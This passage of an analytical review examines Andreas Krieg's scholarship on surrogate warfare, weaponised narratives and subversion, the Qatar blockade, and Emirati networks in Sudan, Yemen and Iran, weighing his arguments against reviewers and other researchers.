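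In *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (GCSP, 2021), which he wrote alone, Rickli says that surrogate war differs from proxy war because technology has become a surrogate "in its own right". He worries most about the spread of this technology. Code is easy to copy, so small states and armed groups can gain abilities that only large states used to have. In 2016 and 2017 ISIS fitted commercial drones with explosives and for a time challenged American control of the air at low altitude. Krieg, by contrast, told Polytechnique Insights that drones were an old trend and that the fundamental change was in information campaigns, the subject of his next book.

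Rickli also cites the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Armenia lost 47 per cent of its combat vehicles and 93 per cent of its artillery in six weeks. These losses show how destructive Azerbaijan's drones were, but Azerbaijan also lost almost 3,000 of its own soldiers, so the drones supported its army more than they replaced it.

### Responsibility in a surrogate war

Krieg and Rickli test surrogate warfare against just war theory in a chapter called "Toward a just surrogate war". They work through the traditional conditions for going to war, and Williams picks out two problems. War should be a last resort, but a government that risks few of its own people may go to war sooner. War also needs a legitimate authority, which is hard to identify when a state subcontracts violence to escape accountability. Krieg later compared surrogate warfare to the "cabinet warfare" of the eighteenth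 century, when princes fought as they pleased, because surrogates let modern governments fight without parliamentary checks.

Autonomous weapons make responsibility even harder to assign. Under the usual doctrine, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. Krieg and Rickli examine how far this chain of responsibility could cover autonomous systems. Williams wishes they had also asked whether the law of armed conflict should apply to software engineers. He thinks they missed a chance to discuss how the culture of technology firms might restrain military uses, although the book mentions that protests by Google's staff helped to end the company's work on Project Maven, an American military AI programme.

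### Reviews and objections

Both reviewers recommended the book. Harry Wingo, who taught at the National Defense University in Washington, reviewed *Surrogate Warfare* in 2020 for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly. He called its argument about machines thorough and convincing, and complained only about its scope. Krieg and Rickli chose Iran for their long case study, but Wingo wanted them to examine a "peer competitor", a rival of comparable strength, at a time when American strategy was turning towards East Asia.

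Krieg and Rickli have answered this only indirectly. In 2016 Krieg left China for later research because, he said, states in Asia had not weakened as they had in the Middle East. He suggested that the United States might rely there on "surrogate diplomacy", with Japan dealing with China on its behalf. Rickli conceded in 2021 that older forms of war would persist because of rising tension between the United States and China. In the Polytechnique Insights interview, Krieg said that great powers, including Russia and China, now avoid major combat operations and use surrogates to compete below the threshold of war.

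Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, with well over 100,000 of its own soldiers, is strong evidence against that answer. Parts of the theory still apply to the war. Western governments sent weapons but no combat troops, and the Wagner Group, Russia's best-known surrogate, mutinied in June 2023. But two national armies did most of the fighting, and Wingo was right to want a harder test than Iran.

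Williams objects most to the chapter on ethics, "probably the weakest" in the book. He finds its history of just war theory crude and its treatment of the conditions for war close to a checklist. More seriously, he says Krieg and Rickli apply old rules to a kind of war they call revolutionary without asking whether the rules should change too. Their best defence is that the old rules are enough to show what is wrong with hidden wars. Krieg's remark about cabinet warfare relies only on the familiar principle that those who start a war should answer to somebody, though this doesn't settle who should answer for an autonomous weapon.

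Some scholars of proxy war object to the word "surrogate". Vladimir Rauta, of the University of Reading, counts "surrogate" and "remote" warfare among the catch-all terms he calls, borrowing a phrase, "bureaucratically convenient". In *Framers, founders, and reformers* (2021), he finds that researchers largely agree on what makes a proxy war: a third party fights with support from a state or non-state actor, the support amounts to an indirect intervention, and the supporter and the third party have a relationship. A drone meets none of these conditions, because it is equipment and cannot bargain, defect or accept support. In *How to Think about Proxy Wars in the Twenty-first Century*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Rauta adds that critics of the term "proxy war" have often wanted mainly to introduce a rival term, though he does not name Krieg or Rickli.

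Krieg's reply, already present in 2016, is that he wants an "umbrella concept" and that "proxy" is a relic of the Cold War. His view of "proxy" is out of date, because Rauta shows that scholars were counting guerrillas and terrorist organisations as proxies by 1984, and the field has grown a great deal since. The umbrella concept is more persuasive as a way to explain why governments avoid sending soldiers, since they can use militias, contractors or drones instead. It is less helpful for explaining what happens next, because a militia can leave for a better offer while a drone can fail through a software fault, and a patron would need quite different precautions against each.

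## Subversion and the analysis of Gulf statecraft

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar. They accused it of funding terrorism and wanted it to close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and break with Iran, among other things. Krieg, whose posting in Qatar ended that year, later edited a book on the crisis, *Divided Gulf* (2019).

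King's College London traces Krieg's work on weaponised narratives to his research on the "Gulf Divide". A weaponised narrative is a story that someone spreads deliberately to divide a society or change what its people and leaders do.

### The blockade of Qatar

Most early explanations of the blockade dealt with Qatar's ties to Iran and its support for Islamist groups. In *The Gulf Rift*, a blog post from the blockade's first month, Krieg (2017) put more weight on a disagreement about what kind of government Arab countries needed. Hamad bin Khalifa, Qatar's emir until 2013, had treated the uprisings of 2011 as a chance to build a more pluralist region. Mohammed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and the most powerful man in the Emirates, saw them as a danger and backed strongmen who could restore order. By 2017 he had won over Mohammed bin Salman, who became Saudi crown prince that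 June.

Krieg described the information campaign in Opinion Internationale's interview *The Gulf Crisis and Qatari blockade* (2018). From 2008, he said, the Emirates worked to improve their image in Washington and put tens of millions of dollars into think tanks, including the Atlantic Council and the Middle East Institute. By 2014 they were using the same connections to attack political Islam and Qatar. In late May 2017 hackers broke into Qatar's state news agency and published invented statements attributed to the emir. Saudi and Emirati media repeated them although Qatar said they were false, and the blockade followed about two weeks later.

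The Middle East Institute published Krieg's own article on the region's rival narratives in 2019, so Emirati money evidently did not keep him out.

Krieg portrays Qatar favourably. He credits Hamad with basing his vision on freedom of speech, but in 2012, while Hamad ruled, a Qatari court sentenced the poet Mohammed al-Ajami to life in prison over his poetry. Krieg did concede in the 2018 interview that the Qatari vision was "arguably naïve".

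*Divided Gulf* has 16 chapters, by Krieg and 13 other writers. The publisher's description in the library record for *Divided Gulf* promises to challenge the "binary view" of the conflict, which is odd, because Krieg's own account has two camps with opposite ideas. The other contributors complicate it:

- Neil Quilliam, of the London think tank Chatham House, argues that national interest was at the heart of Qatar's policy in 2011, since influence abroad would balance the threat from Saudi Arabia. He also notes that the Saudis had sponsored Islamist armed groups in Syria themselves.
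- Giorgio Cafiero thinks Donald Trump's election was probably the most important change behind the decision to act. He quotes Krieg, who called the United States the crisis's "centre of gravity".
- Al-Hashemi (2019), in *Bitter Brethren*, borrows Freud's "narcissism of minor differences", the idea that groups which closely resemble each other can become the bitterest rivals. He adds that an ambitious leader can exploit this, and has Mohammed bin Salman in mind.

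David Roberts called the volume "a useful collection" and liked its variety. He is a colleague of Krieg's in the School of Security Studies (King's College London, *Dr David Roberts*).

Krieg correctly expected no early reconciliation. The blockade lasted until January 2021, when it ended "out of the blue", in the words of *Reflecting on the GCC Crisis*, a later academic volume. Al Jazeera was still broadcasting, and neither side had changed its mind about how to govern Arab countries. If a clash of values was the root cause, it is hard to see why the blockade ended while the clash went on. Quilliam's explanation, which gives more weight to interests and personalities, accounts for the ending better.

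### From a story to a political effect

In *Subversion* (2023), Krieg generalises from the Gulf. He begins by distinguishing facts, which people can observe, from truth, which he treats as a social consensus. In his account, a claim gains political force when enough people accept it, whether or not it is correct.

Krieg describes three kinds of vulnerability that a campaign can exploit. Sociopsychological vulnerabilities come from the shortcuts people rely on because they have limited time and knowledge. They tend to assume that others are honest, they trust members of their own group, and they find a claim more believable after hearing it several times. Infrastructural vulnerabilities lie in the media and online platforms, where editors have lost authority and algorithms show people more of what they already like. Physical vulnerabilities lie in the places where talk turns into action, such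 as the street or a minister's office.

Subversion, in Krieg's sense, is a coordinated campaign of weaponised narratives meant to produce political effects outside the information space. It has six stages. JR Seeger, a former CIA operations officer who reviewed the book in 2024 for the agency's journal Studies in Intelligence, gives a short explanation of each, and together with Krieg's own account they come to this:

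1. Orientation: The campaigners decide what they want to achieve.
2. Identification: They look for grievances, fears and divisions in the target audience.
3. Formulation: They write a story that serves the aim and fits what the audience already believes.
4. Dissemination: They spread it through channels that suit the audience, such as news media, experts, lobbyists or social media accounts.
5. Verification: They measure how far the audience has taken up the story, and adjust it.
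6. Implementation: They turn belief into action, such as a protest or a change of policy.

Verification comes before implementation because a call to action is likely to fail if few people believe the story behind it.

Krieg separates subversion from ordinary propaganda with two scales. One measures mobilisation, from an argument on social media up to a shift in government policy. The other measures how well the campaigners coordinate across the online and physical worlds. Krieg classes a campaign as subversion only if it scores high on both scales. He also considers subversion a means of warfare if it serves a political purpose, works on people's wills and has significant physical effects. Seeger quotes his reasoning that the first effect is not violent, but the riot or sabotage that follows may be.

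This is a very broad use of the word "war". A government that accepted the definition could treat a foreign broadcaster as an attacker whenever a protest turned violent. Krieg sees part of the danger, writing that telling subversion from legitimate dissent is a problem only for democracies, while dictatorships regard all opposition as subversive. But his definition doesn't remove the danger. The Emirates could point out that Al Jazeera encouraged the uprisings of 2011 while Qatar supported the rebels, which looks like a high score on both scales. Krieg could answer that subversion relies on deniability, and everybody knew who owned Al Jazeera.

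Bots, or automated accounts, are a secondary subject in the book. They and human trolls make a story look more popular than it is and intimidate people who disagree. The Social Science Research Council's summary lists "virtual, human, and organizational surrogates" among the means of spreading narratives, so Krieg carries over the idea from *Surrogate Warfare* that software can do some of a patron's work. The book has no chapter on artificial intelligence, although the Midwest Book Review recommended it partly for that subject. It came out only six months after the release of ChatGPT.

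### The Russian and Emirati cases

Krieg begins his analysis of Russia with a military tradition that draws no sharp line between war and peace. He goes back to Soviet "active measures", political warfare that included campaigns against the American neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978, and to "reflexive control", which means feeding opponents information that leads them to freely make the choice the sender wants. In his account, Russia now aims to pollute public debate, weaken trust in institutions and influence decisions. His evidence includes the state outlets RT and Sputnik, election interference, and European populists and "useful idiots" who repeat Russian claims without necessarily taking orders. He also cites the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a poor source.

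This is good evidence of effort and intention, but the evidence of results is much weaker. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked Americans' survey answers to the tweets in their feeds and reported in 2023 that exposure to Russian troll accounts in 2016 had no measurable relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. Their finding covers one platform and one method, so it doesn't rule out effects from hacked emails, for example. But it does show that the number of people a campaign reaches is, on its own, little evidence that it influenced them.

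The Emirati chapter is more original and follows the six stages quite closely. The aim was to stop political Islam after 2011. The campaigners found a receptive audience among Western conservatives and among Arabs who feared disorder. They then portrayed the Muslim Brotherhood, the region's oldest Islamist movement, as a "conveyor belt" to terrorism, and authoritarian rulers as guardians of stability and tolerance. Think tanks, lobbyists and friendly media carried this message to people in power.

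Krieg gives two main examples of Emirati influence affecting politics abroad. He argues that Emirati money and messages helped to mobilise Egyptians against their elected president, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, before the army removed him in July 2013. He also says that Emirati influence helped to shape a British government inquiry into the Brotherhood.

Neither example shows how much effect the stories had. Egyptians had plenty of other reasons to protest, including fuel shortages and Morsi's attempt in November 2012 to put his decrees beyond the reach of the courts, and it was the army that took power. The British inquiry criticised the Brotherhood in 2015, but the government didn't ban it. Krieg accepts that the link between a campaign and a policy is hard to prove and measure. This is awkward for a theory that defines subversion by its effects, because it may be impossible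 to tell whether a given campaign counts as subversion.

The blockade would have been a useful test, because the campaign against Qatar seems to have worked only briefly. Trump tweeted his support for the blockade in June 2017, but by April 2018 he was praising Qatar's efforts against terrorist financing. Krieg said in March 2018 that Qatar's reforms, agreements and investments abroad had undermined the Emirati message.

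Reviewers were more generous. Kiril Avramov, who studies disinformation at the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed the book for Ethics & International Affairs in 2024 and raised no objection. He thought the chapter with the six stages was probably the most valuable part of the theory, and admired the use of one model for two very different states. Seeger called the book essential for intelligence officers. He had mild reservations, saying that it reads like a series of lectures, that subversion is an old practice, and that most American social scientists would call Krieg's "sociopsychology" culture. What struck him most was how much effort foreign governments put into influencing American and European think tanks. He also counted China as a third case study, but only Russia and the Emirates have their own chapters. Chad Briggs reviewed the book for the Journal of Strategic Security in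 2025.

Krieg's remedy is "information resilience", a society's ability to detect, withstand and recover from such campaigns. He recommends media literacy, algorithms that expose people to more varied views, and disclosure of who funds think tanks. Avramov quotes his warning that state control of information "would corrupt the liberal public sphere", which is why Krieg wants civil society to lead. The think tank proposal is the most practical and follows directly from the Emirati case. Disclosure would let readers take a donor's influence into account, though it wouldn't stop donors from buying it.

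### Network-centric statecraft

By January 2026 Krieg had finished another book, on what he calls network-centric statecraft. In an interview on the podcast Unapologetic, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he explained that a state using this approach gains power more through networks of companies, armed groups and individuals than through its own ministries and army. These networks might include merchants, commodity traders, port operators or private military companies. His historical model is the East India Company, which traded, governed and fought on Britain's behalf. The theory keeps the patrons and surrogates of his 2019 book but gives much more attention to business.

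Such a state turns business into power through "weaponized interdependence". The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman popularised the term in 2019 to describe how states exploit a central position in global networks such as the payments system. Krieg applies it more loosely to a state that invests in a port, lends money or runs a trade route, and can ask for political favours once its partner depends on it. He says that China did this first with its Belt and Road loans, and that the Emirates copied it. He sees the same pattern in Emirati deals to manage Afghan airports for the Taliban and the Syrian port of Tartus, both with governments whose ideology the Emirates dislike. He thinks Britain is exposed too, because it relies on American finance, software and AI data centres and could not resist Washington in a serious dispute.

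Krieg's best example is Egypt. It disagrees with the Emirates over Libya, Ethiopia, Gaza and Sudan, but he says it depends too heavily on Emirati money to oppose the Emirates openly without a major backlash. His argument has some merit, but the leverage has limits. *The Destabilising Role of the United Arab Emirates in African Conflicts* (Kurtz, Lacher and Roll, 2026), a paper for the German research institute SWP, reports that Egypt temporarily closed its airspace to Emirati supply flights for one side in Sudan's war. The paper is a useful independent check on Krieg because it covers many of the same topics.

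Krieg uses the term "Axis of Secessionists" for the armed groups and breakaway authorities in the Emirati network. He includes southern separatists in Yemen, Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in Sudan, and the regional authorities of Somaliland and Puntland in Somalia. He models the phrase on Iran's "axis of resistance", and in *Abu Dhabi has built an Axis of Secessionists*, a Geeska interview from 4 January 2026, he said that the two networks were broadly similar. He argued that the Emirates escape sanctions because they host Western bases, buy Western weapons and describe their partners as forces against terrorism.

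The name fits some of them badly. Somaliland and the Yemeni separatists want their own states, but Haftar attacked Tripoli in 2019 to take over Libya's government, and the RSF fought the army for Khartoum. In Ethiopia, the UAE backed the government against rebels, and the government relied on drones from the UAE to stop an advance from Tigray in 2021. Kurtz and colleagues say that the UAE supports "disruptive actors" who want to shift the local balance of power, a description that covers every case.

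### The network in Sudan

The RSF, a paramilitary force under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, has fought Sudan's army since April 2023. Krieg says the Emirates move weapons and money to the RSF through intermediaries, profit from Sudanese gold, and then present themselves as a humanitarian donor or neutral mediator. Other researchers have documented much of this.

The clearest evidence concerns fighters. In *From Bogotá to El Fasher*, a Human Rights Watch report, Shea (2026) presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi company, Global Security Services Group, had since 2024 hired hundreds of Colombian contractors who went to fight beside the RSF. Contractors were in El Fasher in October 2025, when the RSF captured the city and killed and raped civilians on a large scale. In his 2018 briefing, Krieg had already described the Emirates sending Colombians to Yemen. The contractors' role in Sudan contrasts with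 his earlier hope that contractors might protect civilians from atrocities.

According to Kurtz and colleagues, supplies went through Chad, the part of Libya that Haftar controls, and Bosaso in Puntland, which was also a transit point for the Colombians. A United Nations panel listed 458 flights by heavy transport aircraft from Emirati military airports or Bosaso to eastern Libya between October 2024 and the end of 2025, including 239 to Kufra, a hub for supplying the RSF. The Emirates also used money to help keep the routes open, promising Chad's president a $1.5 billion loan in June 2023. When Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Somalia temporarily closed their airspace, more of the traffic moved to Ethiopia, where the Emirates had set up an RSF training camp.

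Krieg's theory also predicts a campaign of stories, and one appeared after the massacre in El Fasher. According to Geeska, Marc Owen Jones of Northwestern University in Qatar analysed roughly 80,000 tweets posted by 21,000 accounts over two weeks in November 2025. Between 89 and 93 per cent showed signs of automation and coordination. They blamed the army for famine, praised the RSF's discipline and called the Emirates a humanitarian actor. Krieg describes Emirati-aligned influencers as "loosely coordinated content farms" that take their main story from a central source. The tweets' timing and wording suggest coordination, but automation doesn't show who paid for it.

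The Emirates deny giving the RSF military support. In 2024 the UN's experts on Sudan called evidence of such support "credible". Their next published report omitted the subject, although a leaked draft had included it, and Emirati officials now cite the published version in their defence. Krieg reads the denials as "a tactic, not a factual claim", meant to give Western governments and investors enough doubt to carry on as before. He may be right, but the denials aren't evidence for his theory, because an innocent government would issue them too. The case against the Emirates has to rest on the flights and the recruits. A list of flights doesn't show what was on board, but together with the Colombians' route it makes the blanket denial very hard to believe.

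Krieg and the SWP researchers differ on how much planning lies behind Abu Dhabi's interventions. Krieg describes a hub in Abu Dhabi that builds a regional order around itself. Kurtz and colleagues write that the interventions "do not necessarily follow a coherent overarching strategy". They describe a small circle of decision-makers that until recently faced almost no political consequences, with motives that include trade, rivalry with Saudi Arabia, hostility to the Brotherhood and the personal connections of ruling-family members. They do find a consistent approach to projecting power, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. The changing supply routes could reflect either planning or improvisation, and the present evidence for the methods is stronger than the evidence for a master plan.

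They also warn against treating the conflict in Sudan as merely a proxy war. It has its own causes, and Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Turkey and Iran have all supported the army. This complicates Krieg's contrast between an Emirati project that breaks states up and a Saudi one that respects sovereignty. Saudi Arabia may prefer recognised governments, but arming one can also prolong a war.

Events in Yemen overtook Krieg's analysis. In the Geeska interview he said that the southern separatists still held key ports and islands, and he saw the Emirati withdrawal as part of a familiar pattern of stepping back and leaving clients in charge. Kurtz and colleagues, however, say that Saudi Arabia had forced the Emirates out. Later that month Krieg said that the Saudis had reversed the separatists' gains. The Emirates' network of clients and contracts evidently gave them little protection once Saudi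 Arabia, their larger neighbour, lost patience.

### Iran before and during the war

Krieg discussed Iran on Unapologetic in January 2026, during large protests there and about a month before the United States and Israel went to war with it. He considered the protests genuine, the latest and largest in a series going back to the late 2000s. He said outside powers wanted different outcomes. The Trump administration cared little about democracy and hoped to change the regime's behaviour and open a large market, roughly as China had opened in the 1980s. Israel would have been content with a divided Iran, even one in civil war. The Gulf states feared that chaos would spread to them and told Trump that it would also reduce their investment in America.

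He judged that Washington was closer "at the moment" to the Gulf position than to Israel's. The qualification was wise, because the administration soon joined Israel in the war. The war is stronger evidence against his broader claim that economic pressure was replacing military force in American policy and that the neoconservatives were being pushed aside. He had accurately reported the Gulf states' fears, which proved justified when Iran attacked the Emirates and the war badly affected Saudi Arabia too.

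Krieg called the Emirates the most hawkish Gulf state towards Iran. He said they had let Israel use their territory for spying, but had also let companies close to Iran's Revolutionary Guard launder money and sell oil through Dubai and Sharjah. He described their tolerance of these companies as an "insurance policy", because it gave powerful Iranians a reason to leave the Emirates alone. Whatever its purpose, the arrangement did not prevent Iranian attacks once the war began.

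The network in Africa also kept operating during the war. Kurtz and colleagues report that suspicious cargo flights from the Emirates to Ethiopia, apparently carrying supplies for the RSF, continued while the Emirates were under Iranian attack.
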